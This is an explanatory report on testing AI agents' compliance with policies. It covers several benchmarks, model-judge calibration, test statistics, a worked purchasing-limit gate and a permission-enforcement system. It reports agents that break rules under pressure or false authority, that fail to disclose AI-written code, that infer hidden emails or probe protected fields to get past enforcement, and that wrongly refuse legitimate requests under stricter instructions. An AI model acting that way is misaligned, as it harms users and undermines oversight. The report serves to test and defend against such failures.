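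Xue and colleagues compared RAFT's tests for six sets of exchange rules with tests that financial firms already used. RAFT reached an average F1 of 91.7 percent, close to the 93.9 percent of three experienced test engineers. Language models that wrote tests directly from the regulations reached only 21.9 percent. RAFT took 2.5 hours, including expert review, and the engineers took 5.7.

These scores measure how closely the tests resemble existing ones. The firms' trading software was confidential, so the researchers couldn't run the tests on it to see how many bugs the tests would find. The tests are also for conventional software, which gives the same answer to the same order every time. An agent may treat two cases from the same group differently because of how the customer phrased one.

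### Pressure from the user

AgenTest therefore varies how the simulated customer behaves, using 67 strategies grouped by the kind of rule they test. A customer might consent before the agent has listed the details, narrowly miss a condition, state a false premise, or ask to change somebody else's booking.

Quan and colleagues tested the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-Bench against 551 situations of this kind. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents broke the rule in 89. When the simulated customer only made the request and answered questions, the tests exposed only 6. A company that tested only plain requests would have concluded that these agents almost always followed the rules.

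The researchers reviewed every run by hand before counting a violation, which matters because 12 percent of the 551 situations misstated the rule. About two thirds of those faulty situations came from rules that a model had inferred from general knowledge of the business. The paper reports that AgenTest found 3.4 times as many violations as three other test methods combined, but this comparison favours AgenTest because it counts violations using AgenTest's own list of situations.

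*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much different kinds of pressure reduce compliance. Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, rewrites ordinary office requests so that they seem to come from a senior executive, carry a tight deadline, appeal to sympathy or are vague. Across six models, compliance fell by an average of 49 percentage points under apparent authority, 38 under vagueness, 35 under urgency and 29 under appeals to sympathy.

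All six models are now old, and there is some reason to doubt the exact figures. In the paper's breakdown by subject area, 22 of 25 compliance rates are exact multiples of five, which is unlikely for measurements over thousands of scenarios. The ranking is still a useful guide to what to test first. A customer-facing agent may rarely hear from a "chief executive", but an internal purchasing or HR agent could.

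### Choosing the evidence

A test also needs evidence for deciding whether the agent passed. The three main kinds are the final state of the database or files, the tool calls in the trace, and the text of the conversation.

The final state is the easiest to check, but it often doesn't show the violation. In one of Quan and colleagues' examples, a customer named Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's booking. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The database is in a valid state afterward, and nothing in the booking shows that the wrong person made the request. About 60 percent of the runs with a violation left no visible sign of it in the final state.

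The wording of a rule usually determines which evidence a tester needs. For a limit on the number of bags, the final state is enough. To check that the agent looked up a booking before changing it, the tester needs the order of tool calls. If the agent has to state a price before asking for consent, the tester also needs the text of the agent's messages. Code can check states and calls, while text usually needs a model judge. AgenTest's judge has to support its verdict with quotations from the trace, and the result remains undecided if the quotations don't appear there.

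### Why a test needs a "not applicable" outcome

Many rules don't apply to a given run. If an agent never cancels a booking, the run can't be used to test the cancellation rule. Counting such runs as passes would make an idle agent look fully compliant.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into SWE-CC, a benchmark for coding agents. A language model extracted 1,759 rules from the contribution guidelines of 12 open-source software projects, including Django and SymPy. Of these, 989 concerned something that a run leaves evidence of. The researchers kept the 823 mandatory rules and left out the 166 recommendations.

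A language model then wrote a checker in ordinary code for each of the 823 rules. Each checker has a precondition, which selects whatever the rule applies to, and a postcondition, which tests whether the agent complied. For example, a SymPy rule limits the first line of a commit message (the note that accompanies a change to the code) to 71 characters. The checker selects every commit the agent made and measures its first line. If the agent made no commit, the result is "not applicable". If the rule applies but the run lacks the necessary evidence, the checker gives no verdict.

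A compliance rate can mislead even with these outcomes. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a careless one-line commit without a description triggers 6 rules and satisfies them all, so it scores 100 percent. A careful submission with a description and release notes triggers 24 and satisfies 23, so it scores 96 percent. Dang and colleagues therefore also report the share of rules that each run triggers.

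Of the 823 rules, 304 never applied in 8,000 runs, mostly because the agents were fixing bugs and the rules concerned other work, such as retiring an old function. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about whether agents follow these 304 rules. A company should list such rules separately in its test report and write tasks that trigger them.

Of the 823 checkers, 767 have three test examples: one that satisfies the rule, one that violates it and one to which it doesn't apply. Two software engineers also reviewed a sample of 150 checkers. From their verdicts, the researchers estimate that 87 percent of all the checkers are correct. The most common fault was a precondition that applied the checker to cases the rule doesn't cover.

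### How coding agents did on SWE-CC

The 8,000 runs covered 500 bug-fixing tasks, four models and two agent frameworks. In half the runs, the agent received the address of the project's guidelines and an instruction to read them. In the other half, it found the rules in a local file.

With only the address, the agents violated 43.1 percent of the applicable rules on which the checkers reached a verdict, though they fixed the bug in 75 to 94 percent of runs, depending on the model and framework. They tried to open the guidelines in 29 percent of runs and obtained any rule text in 13 percent. With the local file, average compliance rose from about 57 to 66 percent, and the share of fixed bugs hardly changed. The agents nearly always opened the local file but still broke about a third of the rules, so failing to find the rules explains only part of the violations.

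Among the runs that fixed the bug, half of the violations appeared only in the trace. For instance, an agent might have submitted good code without first running the project's tests. Compliance was highest for programming style, at 84 percent, probably because models have seen so much code in the usual style. It was lowest for the projects' rules on AI-assisted work, at 15 to 21 percent, because agents often failed to disclose that an AI had written the code.

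The violation rate may be somewhat too high because a checker with an overly broad precondition can report violations where its rule doesn't apply. In addition, more than half of the checkers are approximate. For example, the checker for Django's rule that commit messages should be in the past tense looks for verbs that end in "-ed" or appear on a list of irregular forms. But using only the 294 exact checkers changed no compliance rate by more than 4.7 percentage points.

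### Generating tests with ASSERT

Code can check SWE-CC's rules because the researchers discarded those that need human judgment. ASSERT, an open-source tool that Microsoft (2026) announced in June, uses a model as the judge, so it can handle vaguer requirements.

Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how ASSERT derives tests from a developer's description of the desired behaviour. ASSERT turns the description into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which a policy expert can edit. It then generates conversations that vary the task, the type of user and the available tools, runs them on the agent, and records the traces. A judge gives a verdict on each trace, along with a reason, the relevant policy and the action that decided the verdict.

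Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a trial on a demonstration agent for bank customers. The agent was required to have verified authorisation before reading or changing the data of sensitive customers. It had a working authorisation check for deposit accounts, but the bank later added loans, brokerage and client records, and none of those services used the check. ASSERT's tests found the gap because the requirement didn't mention a particular service and the tests covered all of them.

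The developers then ran the same 72 prompts against three versions of the agent. The original broke the requirement in 8 percent of cases, the version with stricter instructions in 6 percent, and the version with one coded rule for all services in none.

The trial also included 120 cases in which customers used pressure or false authority to obtain something. Stricter instructions and a separate classifier each stopped every forbidden action. However, the agent with stricter instructions mishandled 47 percent of legitimate requests, while the agent with the classifier mishandled 27 percent, no more than the original agent did. Both fixes would have scored perfectly on a test suite without legitimate requests.

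The tool's own developer ran these small trials on synthetic cases. In another internal comparison, ASSERT's tests covered only about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as tests from a simpler method. Microsoft warns that vague specifications lead to vague tests and that the results do not certify compliance.

### Fixed and regenerated tests

Microsoft recommends freezing the test cases before comparing fixes. If the cases change along with the agent, nobody can tell which change affected the score. But a fixed set becomes less useful over time, because its cases can end up in a model's training data and developers may adjust the agent to pass those particular cases.

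MAC-Bench generates new environments for each evaluation, so an agent can't pass by remembering that the right answer involved a particular customer or table. Zhao and colleagues extracted 847 rules from sources such as the EU's data protection regulation, the AI Act and security standards, and generated 4,128 scenarios from them. For each scenario, a language model writes code for mock databases, servers and files, varying the data and table layouts. This produced more than 20,640 different test instances for each model configuration.

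However, nobody can review so many environments by hand, and a badly generated one may make it impossible for the agent to comply. A company could keep a reviewed, fixed suite for comparing versions of its agent and generate a smaller fresh set from the same rules before each release. If the agent does much better on the fixed suite than on the fresh set, it has probably adapted to the fixed cases.

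### Seeding faults to test the suite

If a test suite finds no violations, the agent may be compliant or the tests may be weak. A tester can find out which by deliberately breaking the agent and checking whether the suite detects the resulting violations. Software engineers call the general method *mutation testing*.

Suppose an agent must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a tester changes the threshold in its instructions to $15,000. Tests with deposits of $12,000 and $50,000 both appear to cover the reporting rule, but only the $12,000 test would expose the fault, because the faulty agent would still report the $50,000 deposit.

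In *REGATTA*, Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026) applied this method to 180 generated test suites. They wrote checklists for five areas: fintech, insurance and health care in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each area has 25 requirements and 5 seeded faults, for a total of 125 requirements and 25 faults. Three language models generated 60 suites each, using four prompting methods. Each suite has 30 scenarios.

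A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, first decided which requirements each suite tested. A suite's coverage is the share of its area's 25 requirements that at least one scenario tests. On average, only 34 percent of the relevant suites tested a given requirement. Five requirements were tested in more than 90 percent of the relevant suites, while 22 of the 125 were tested in none, including administrative duties, banks' capital ratios and consumer disclosures about interest rates. The suites covered well-known subjects such as money laundering and privacy better.

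The judge then assessed in two ways whether each suite could expose the faults. At the design stage, it read the scenarios and decided whether any of them should reveal each fault. At the execution stage, an agent with the faults in its instructions responded to the scenarios, and the judge decided whether each fault was visible in a response. The table gives the share of faults that the suites exposed at the design stage, then at the execution stage.

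| Seeded fault | Suites by Claude Sonnet 4 | Suites by Qwen 2.5 72B | Suites by Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | 75% → 63% | 32% → 72% | 62% → 57% |
| Missing regulation | 87% → 95% | 78% → 98% | 82% → 95% |
| Acting outside its role | 45% → 32% | 17% → 35% | 32% → 18% |
| Weakness to manipulation | 67% → 20% | 30% → 17% | 70% → 28% |
| Wrong calculation of a metric | 20% → 38% | 22% → 40% | 18% → 43% |

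The largest drop was for manipulation. Many suites contained scenarios that looked suitable for exposing this weakness, but the faulty agent rarely gave in to them. Calculation errors were caught more often than the scenarios suggested, because they also appeared in responses to unrelated questions. A company that only read through its tests would have overestimated how well they caught manipulation and underestimated how well they caught calculation errors.

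Overall, the design and execution stages disagreed on about a third of the combinations of suite and fault. To check whether this was random variation, Luong Tuan and Sanyal repeated the US insurance part with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent and judge. Two executions of the same suites agreed in 91.7 percent of cases, but the design and execution stages agreed in only 53.6 percent, slightly below the 54.9 percent expected by chance. For US insurance, reading the scenarios did not help predict which faults the suite would expose.

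The study can't show precisely how well each suite detects each fault. The researchers put all five of an area's faults into the agent at once, so one fault may have hidden or triggered another. They also didn't test the agent without faults, so some detected failures could be its ordinary mistakes. A company can avoid both problems by seeding one fault at a time and comparing the results with those of the unchanged agent.

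Each scenario was a single message, and the main study tested only one agent. Manipulation often takes several messages, so longer scenarios might have exposed more of that weakness.

### Errors in REGATTA's checklist

After the runs, Luong Tuan and Sanyal had AI agents compare every item on the checklist with the original legal sources. Luong Tuan, the first author, then reviewed the 30 items that the agents had flagged as misstating a rule. The 125 items ended up in these groups:

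| Result of the audit | Items |
|---|---|
| Misstates the rule in force | 24 |
| Other superseded or incorrect citation | 46 |
| Only non-binding, unidentifiable or unverifiable sources | 31 |
| Verified clean | 24 |

No person checked the items that the AI agents had not flagged as misstatements, including the 24 clean items. No lawyer reviewed the audit. Seven of the 25 seeded faults also misstated the rule they were meant to break.

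The mean coverage of 34 percent is measured against the checklist as written, including the rules it gets wrong. A suite could gain credit for testing a requirement that doesn't exist, and an agent that follows the actual law could fail. These errors affect the comparison of the design and execution stages less, because that comparison depends mainly on whether a suite exposes a known deviation, even if the deviation's legal basis is faulty.

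Luong Tuan and Sanyal deserve credit for publishing the audit, and they state that the checklist needs correction before anyone uses it as legal ground truth. But they had apparently already used it that way in June 2026, when their paper *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* scored test suites against a "ground-truth checklist" of 125 requirements from primary sources. The paper reported that suites generated from an ontology, a structured description of an industry and its rules, covered 48.3 percent of the requirements, while suites built around invented user types covered 33.1 percent.

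The two papers almost certainly use the same checklist and runs. Both have five areas, 25 faults, three generating models and 5,400 scenarios. In both, Claude's suites detect an average of about 59 percent of the faults by design and 50 percent in execution. A small doubt remains because the papers give different numbers for a few of the Vietnamese decrees, and REGATTA doesn't cite the June study.

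If the checklist is the same, the 48.3 percent figure doesn't measure coverage of the law. The difference between the two methods could still be real, because both were measured against the same flawed list. However, the June study relied on a safeguard that REGATTA later reported was defective. The safeguard was meant to withhold 30 percent of the ontology's rules from the generator, so that the generator couldn't simply reproduce the checklist's items. A later inspection of the code found that the safeguard had withheld nothing in three areas and only one or two items in the other two.

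A company that writes its own checklist can make the same mistakes. Someone other than the author of each item should compare it with the current source before the company uses it to score anything.

### Calibrating the judge

A model judge that scores tests needs to be checked against human experts. In REGATTA, a financial expert assessed 50 pairs of scenario and fault without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had decided that the scenario exposed the fault in 25 pairs and failed to in the other 25. The expert agreed with the judge on 43 pairs (86 percent), which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 after correcting for chance agreement.

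In all seven disagreements, the judge had credited a scenario that the expert rejected, usually because it touched on the fault's topic without forcing the faulty agent to behave differently. This pattern is more useful than the kappa because it shows that the judge was too lenient at the design stage, which explains part of the drop between design and execution. The judge was also too lenient in all five disagreements on 40 executed tests.

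Raw agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. In REGATTA's repeated test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o agreed on 98.6 percent of 7,816 responses, but neither found a visible fault in 7,617 of them. They agreed on only about 90 of the other 199. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 across all the responses.

A company should therefore give its experts a sample with enough cases of each verdict, and count missed violations and false alarms separately. The experts should label the cases without seeing the judge's answers. At least two should label the same cases, since a judge can't be expected to agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In Microsoft's validation of ASSERT, judges typically agreed with people in 80 to 90 percent of cases, and people agreed with each other in about 90 percent. REGATTA's main check had only one expert, so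 it's unclear how often a second would have agreed.

The comparison is valid only for the judge and instructions that the company tested. When GPT-4o replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as REGATTA's judge, mean coverage fell from 34 to 25 percent, although the two models ranked the requirements similarly. A company that switches judges between releases could mistake a stricter judge for a worse test suite.

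### Repeating runs

Even with a calibrated judge, a single run isn't conclusive, because the agent may behave differently next time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that common testing tools such as PyTest were designed for conventional software. It recommends "distributional assertions", which set a criterion across many runs, such as a minimum pass rate.

*AgentAssay* (2026) gives an example configuration for testing an agent that sends support tickets to the right department. It specifies 50 trials, a required pass rate of 90 percent and a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the results are clear enough. After every trial, such a test updates a ratio that compares how likely the results so far would be under two possible pass rates.

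Suppose a team would accept a pass rate of 90 percent but not one of 80 percent. Each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of the lower rate by 0.2/0.1, or 2, and each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. With the error limits in the example, 5 percent for wrongly rejecting a good agent and 10 percent for wrongly accepting a bad one, the test rejects the agent once the ratio reaches 18 and accepts it once the ratio falls to about 0.105. Starting from the first trial, that takes five failures in a row or 20 passes in a row, and longer if the results are mixed.

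The team should apply the criterion to each important rule separately, because an average over the whole suite can hide a rule that the agent breaks every time. The team should also set the required pass rate according to how much harm a violation could cause, since 90 percent may be fine for support tickets but not for patient records.

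## Worked example: a purchasing limit from sentence to gate and tests

Koch's table of purchasing requirements includes the sentence "Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval". An engineer must settle several questions that this sentence leaves open before writing the gate. The company in this example and its figures are fictional.

### Settling what the sentence means

The engineer lists the open questions and takes them to the policy owner, the head of procurement. She settles each in one line:

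| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Does the amount include tax? | No, but it includes delivery and other charges |
| How do other currencies count? | In euros, at the finance department's rate for the day of the order |
| Does an order of exactly EUR 5,000 need approval? | No, because it is not "above" the limit |
| Do several orders count as one purchase? | Yes, if they go to the same supplier on the same day |
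| What if the agent amends an order later? | The new total counts on the original date, and any approval lapses |
| Who may approve? | The head of procurement or her deputy, but never the person who requested the purchase |
| How long does an approval last? | 48 hours, for one order |

Public bodies have had to answer some of the same questions. The European Central Bank's article *Calculation of the estimated value of a contract* excludes value-added tax but includes fees, travel costs and contract renewals. The EU's procurement directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Threshold amounts*, covers contracts "equal to or greater than" its thresholds. An engineer who copied that comparison would stop every order of exactly 5,000 euros, and round amounts are common in purchasing.

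The ECB forbids splitting a procurement "with the intention of avoiding" its procedures, while the EU directive, in *Scope, Definitions and General Principles*, forbids splitting one "with the effect of" escaping the directive, unless objective reasons justify it. A gate can't determine why someone placed two orders, but it can add up their values. The head of procurement therefore chose a rule based on effect and left the approver to judge the reasons.

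The head of procurement also had to choose a period for the limit. *Split Purchases*, the US Army's rules for purchasing cards, does not count it as splitting when a buyer orders goods for $6,000 on Monday and learns on Wednesday that the same customer needs another $5,000 worth. A running total over a week would stop the second order anyway, but a one-day total would let an agent order the rest after midnight. *Splitting of Purchases*, guidelines from the US college BPCC, covers requests for the same item within a week. She chose one day, plus a weekly report of suppliers that received more than 5,000 euros in seven days without an approval.

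The engineer can now write the rule as a structured record:

```
id:          PUR-07
source:      Purchasing policy, section 3: "Purchases above
             EUR 5,000 require human approval"
actor:       Purchasing agent
action:      Create or amend a purchase order
condition:   Orders to one supplier on one day total more than
             EUR 5,000.00, without VAT, with delivery and charges
exceptions:  None
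decision:    Hold the order until an authorised person approves it
approver:    Head of procurement or deputy, not the requester
validity:    48 hours, one order, no changes
evidence:    Gate log and approval record
owner:       Head of procurement
```

### From one order to a running total

A first version of the gate might check each order by itself:

```
if order.amount > 5000:
    ask for approval
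```

Suppose two employees each ask the agent for three laptops at 1,000 euros apiece. The agent sends two orders of 3,000 euros to the same supplier on the same day. The gate checks each order separately against the 5,000-euro limit and allows both, so the company spends 6,000 euros without approval, even though nobody tried to evade the limit.

*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, has budgets of this kind. They are ceilings for each authorisation, "not running balances", and the protocol leaves cumulative spending to other software. For the purchasing agent, the gate has to keep the total:

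```
function check(order):
    lock(order.supplier)
    net    = value of order in euro cents, without VAT
    others = total of other orders to order.supplier
             on order.date, placed or pending

    if others + net <= 500000:
        mark order as placed
        return ALLOW

    a = approval for exactly this order
    if a exists, is unused and is at most 48 hours old,
       and a.approver is authorised and is not the requester:
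        mark a as used
        mark order as placed
        return ALLOW

    mark order as pending
    return ASK_FOR_APPROVAL
```

The first laptop order brings the total to 3,000 euros and goes through. The second would bring it to 6,000, so the gate holds it. The lock makes the gate finish one order before checking another to the same supplier, so parallel calls can't each pass the check and together exceed the limit. Amounts are in whole cents because computers store many decimal fractions inexactly.

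Pending orders also count toward the total. Otherwise the agent could place a third order, for 1,500 euros, while the second was waiting for approval. The approver would think she was approving a total of 6,000 euros when it was 7,500. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, also includes outstanding reservations in its daily, weekly and monthly totals. If the approver refuses an order, the gate has to remove it from the total.

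EU payment law offers a model for the approval. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that confirms an online payment is valid only for the amount and payee that the customer agreed to. An answer published by the EBA, the EU's banking authority, cites a rule that ties the code for a batch of payments to the total amount and the specific payees. The purchasing approver likewise needs to see the day's total next to the order, because a request to approve 3,000 euros would otherwise look like a mistake.

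*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a way to keep the order unchanged while it waits for approval. The system stores a copy of the complete call and resumes from that copy after approval. The agent can work on something else in the meantime.

The gate marks an order as placed before the purchasing tool runs. The gate in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) also deducts from its limits before the call, and it doesn't reverse the deduction if the call fails. This is cautious because a supplier may have received an order even if the connection broke before it replied. In the purchasing example, a retry under the same order number doesn't count twice, but a retry of an approved order needs a new approval.

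The running total still misses some split purchases. The Army's examples include buying similar items from several merchants, and several cardholders under one supervisor buying the same thing. The gate would allow three laptops from each of two shops. It can catch orders from two agents to one supplier only if both agents share the same running total.

### Twelve tests

The tests use invented exchange rates of 1.08 dollars and 0.90 pounds to the euro. Unless a test involves several orders, the supplier has received no other orders that day. No approval exists unless the test includes one.

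| Test | Euros that count | Expected result | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of €4,999.99 | 4,999.99 | Goes through | Limit too low |
| Order of €5,000.00 | 5,000.00 | Goes through | "At least" instead of "more than" |
| Order of €5,000.01 | 5,000.01 | Waits for approval | Rounding to whole euros |
| Order of €5,950.00 including 19% VAT | 5,000.00 | Goes through | Counting the tax |
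| Two €3,000 orders to one supplier on one day | 3,000, then 6,000 | First goes through, second waits | Checking orders singly |
| Order of $5,300 | 4,907.41 | Goes through | Ignoring the currency |
| Order of £4,600 | 5,111.11 | Waits | Ignoring the currency |
| Order of €6,000, approved an hour ago | 6,000 | Goes through | Blocking everything above the limit |
| Order of €6,000 to supplier 118, with an approval for a €6,000 order to supplier 204 | 6,000 | Waits | Accepting any approval |
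| Order of €6,000, approved 49 hours ago | 6,000 | Waits | Ignoring the expiry |
| Order of €4,000, amended to €5,500 three days later | 4,000, then 5,500 | Order goes through, amendment waits | Checking only new orders |
| Order of €4,000, a €2,000 credit for returned goods, then an order of €3,000, all on one day | 4,000, then 7,000 | Second order waits | Subtracting credits |

The first three tests use the boundary values described in the previous section. The dollar and pound orders both test whether the gate accounts for currency. A gate that ignored currency would hold the dollar order unnecessarily but let the pound order through without approval. The second failure is more serious, and a suite with only the dollar order would miss it.

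The last test comes from *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator PCAOB's standard for auditing financial controls. It warns that a control designed for positive amounts stops working when credits appear. If the gate subtracted the 2,000-euro credit, the total would be 4,000 − 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 euros, and the second order would pass. Nobody had asked the head of procurement about returns. She decides that credits don't reduce the day's total, and the engineer adds this as an eighth decision.

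All twelve tests send fixed orders directly to the gate, which is ordinary code, so one run per test is enough until someone changes the code or its settings.

### If a model judge enforced the limit

If the company used a model judge instead of the gate, some decisions would be wrong. The agent places 10,000 orders a month, and 200 need approval. A judge that catches 95 percent of those 200 stops 190 and misses 10. If it also stops 1 percent of the other 9,800, it wrongly blocks 98.

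This judge would classify 98.9 percent of orders correctly. But it would let through ten purchases a month without the required approval, and about a third of the 288 orders it stopped would be legitimate.

The share of stops that are wrong depends heavily on how rare the large orders are. If only 20 of the 10,000 orders needed approval, the same judge would catch 19 and stop about 100 legitimate orders, so more than four in five of its stops would be wrong.

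The gate is the better choice for this limit. For a rule that only a judge can check, the company should repeat the calculation with its own volumes. In the original example, halving the false-block rate would release 49 orders a month, while halving the share of missed violations would catch five more violations.

### What 300 runs without a violation show

The company also has to test the agent, gate and purchasing tools together, because the agent might bypass the gate, for instance by emailing an order to the supplier. Suppose the testers give the agent 300 different requests that require approval, and no order reaches a supplier without approval. The observed share of runs with a violation is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

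If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no violation in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on medical trials, gives the exact solution:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the *rule of three*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs, the exact bound is 0.99 percent and the rule gives 1 percent. With 200 large purchases a month, a true violation rate of 1 percent would mean an average of two unapproved purchases a month, so the result is reassuring but doesn't rule out violations.

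*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI tests and warns that a clean result bounds the failure rate only for the kind of situation tested. If all 300 requests were for office supplies, they would provide little evidence about consulting contracts. The testers must also fix the number of runs in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound for a text detector, notes that deciding when to stop based on the results requires a different method.

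Repeated runs of similar tests justify less confidence than the same number of varied tests. Suppose the testers wrote only 30 requests and ran each ten times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. Repetition reveals the inconsistency but adds no new tasks. If the agent mishandles orders with two delivery addresses and none of the 30 requests has two, repeating them won't expose the fault.

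Kaur estimates the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per request, and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same request, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With ten runs per request and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 runs are then equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55, and the bound is about 5.5 percent.

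Kaur treats such figures as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. The testers would also have to get the correlation from another source, because 300 identical results contain no information about it.

The correlation can be high. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times, which made the ten ratings worth between one and two independent ones. An agent's runs may be less correlated than those ratings. But at a correlation of 0.5, no number of repeats makes a request worth more than two independent runs, so 30 requests could never be worth more than 60 independent runs. Writing 300 different requests takes more work but gives much stronger evidence.

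### The auditor's file

Under AS 2201, an auditor has to test the gate directly. She can't conclude that it works just because the accounts show no improper purchases. For a fully automated control, she can rely on an earlier test if the company's controls over program changes are effective and she verifies that the control hasn't changed. The PCAOB adds that such a control may depend on tables and settings, which here include the exchange rates.

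COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations, lists typical evidence, such as a register of thresholds and a table showing who holds which powers. For the purchasing limit, the file could contain:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | The policy sentence, the eight decisions with reasons, the head of procurement's name and the date |
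| Rule and gate | Record PUR-07, the code, its version and the date it went live |
| Settings | The limit, the exchange rates for each day, and who changed either one |
| Powers | A list showing that nobody can both change the gate and approve orders |
| Gate tests | The twelve tests with expected and actual results |
| System test | 0 violations in 300 runs, one per request; how the testers chose the requests; what counted as a violation; the model and gate versions; the upper bound of 1 percent |
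| Operation | Each order with the day's total and the gate's decision; for approved orders, also the requester, the approver, the time and the exact order |

The system test needs this much detail because a reported rate of 0 percent can't be interpreted without the number of trials, how the testers selected them and what they counted as an error (*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, 2026). The exchange rates are worth checking separately. In an example from COSO, a wrong currency setting delayed a company's month-end accounts by two days, and the company then began validating its rates every morning.

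The auditor should take her sample of purchases from the suppliers' invoices, not from the gate's log. She can add up each supplier's orders by day and look for an approval wherever the total exceeds 5,000 euros. If an invoice for one of the agent's orders has no matching entry in the log, the order reached the supplier without passing through the gate.

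## Approving, versioning and updating the rules

The purchasing company now has a gate, twelve tests and a file for its auditor. Someone will eventually want to change its 5,000-euro limit. Even if the company worked carefully on the original rule, an engineer might raise the limit at a manager's request without telling the head of procurement, or one team's agent might keep following the old limit for months.

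### Who may change what

Legal, risk or business staff should decide what a rule means, as the head of procurement did. Engineers write the gate and its settings. Testers who report to neither group decide the expected results and run the tests, so that the tests don't repeat an engineer's misreading of the rule.

The agent should have no write access, direct or indirect, to the policy, the gate, the gate's settings or the tests. For example, a coding agent that can merge changes into the repository that holds the gate's code can remove its own limits. The agent can still draft changes for people to review.

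A company can also make it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten one. For example, it might require two people to sign a change that loosens a rule but let one person tighten a rule immediately and notify the others afterwards. This works well for a purchasing limit, since wrongly holding an order usually causes only a delay. It is riskier in a hospital, where a hasty restriction could keep a record from the doctor treating the patient, so someone there should review emergency restrictions within hours.

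*PolicyBank* (2026) explores the opposite approach, in which nobody edits the rules and the agent uses feedback to revise its own reading of a written policy. It addresses a real problem, which is that written policies often differ from what the organisation wants. But feedback can mislead the agent. For example, if nobody complains about generous refunds, it could conclude that the refund limit doesn't matter. It would be safer for the agent to propose such changes in interpretation to the policy owner.

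### A ceiling that teams can only lower

In a large company, one department can't approve every rule for every agent without delaying everyone. But if each team writes its own rules, a team may give its agent data that the department responsible for it would never have released.

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) propose Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a system that sits between agents and their tools and divides authority over agents' permissions. The data owner writes a policy that sets the maximum permissions for any agent. The team that runs an agent can add its own policy, which can only remove permissions.

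For example, the owner of an issue tracker might let agents read summaries but not restricted notes, and hold changes to critical issues until the on-call lead approves them. A team could then limit its agent to one project and 100 records per request, but it couldn't give the agent access to the restricted notes. Instead of refusing an exchange, OBPE can also narrow a search or remove fields from the result.

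The main guarantee is that adding an agent policy never permits more than the owner's policy alone:

Plan(κ; S, P) ≤ Plan(κ; S, none)

Here *κ* is the tool call and its context, *S* is the owner's policy and *P* is the agent's. The sign ≤ means that the right side permits everything the left side permits. The proof relies on how the rules combine. Every call is denied by default, and only an owner's rule can make it eligible. When an agent rule is combined with the owner's rules, the stricter restriction applies, so the smaller record limit is used and a field stays visible only if both policies allow it.

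The guarantee depends on five conditions:

- The platform identifies each agent reliably, and every call and response passes through OBPE.
- The policies and the description of the data stay fixed during a decision, and a call without an owner's permission is denied.
- Search filters from both policies apply together. If the tool can't combine them, OBPE denies the call.
- OBPE removes a field from an update only if the stored value then stays unchanged.
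- A held call stays exactly as it was until an authorised person decides, and is denied if nobody does so in time.

The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the owner's policy. Adding a permission to that policy can raise the limit on what every agent may be allowed to do, so it needs the most careful approval. The proof also can't establish that the owner chose a sensible limit.

Millstone and colleagues, who work for the data-platform vendor Redpanda, tested OBPE in 3,621 trials with four models. The 71 tasks used simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which track work and support requests. In the main comparison, agents received six data-handling rules in their instructions and worked either with or without OBPE.

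| Share of trials | Instructions only | Instructions and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent completed a forbidden change | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did permitted work without a failure or disclosure | 22.0% | 58.9% |

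A model judge scored the last two rows. Many tasks were variants of one scenario. With each scenario weighted equally, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

Agents did less of what users asked partly because twelve of the tasks included a request that OBPE should deny or hold. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the trial can't show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

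Some information still got out. In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched on the hidden email field and learned from the number of results which names the field contained. The simulated tools also handled combined filters wrongly in 116 trials of the main comparison, which violated the third condition. Excluding those trials changed the reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points, but a real connection to a company's systems could have the same fault.

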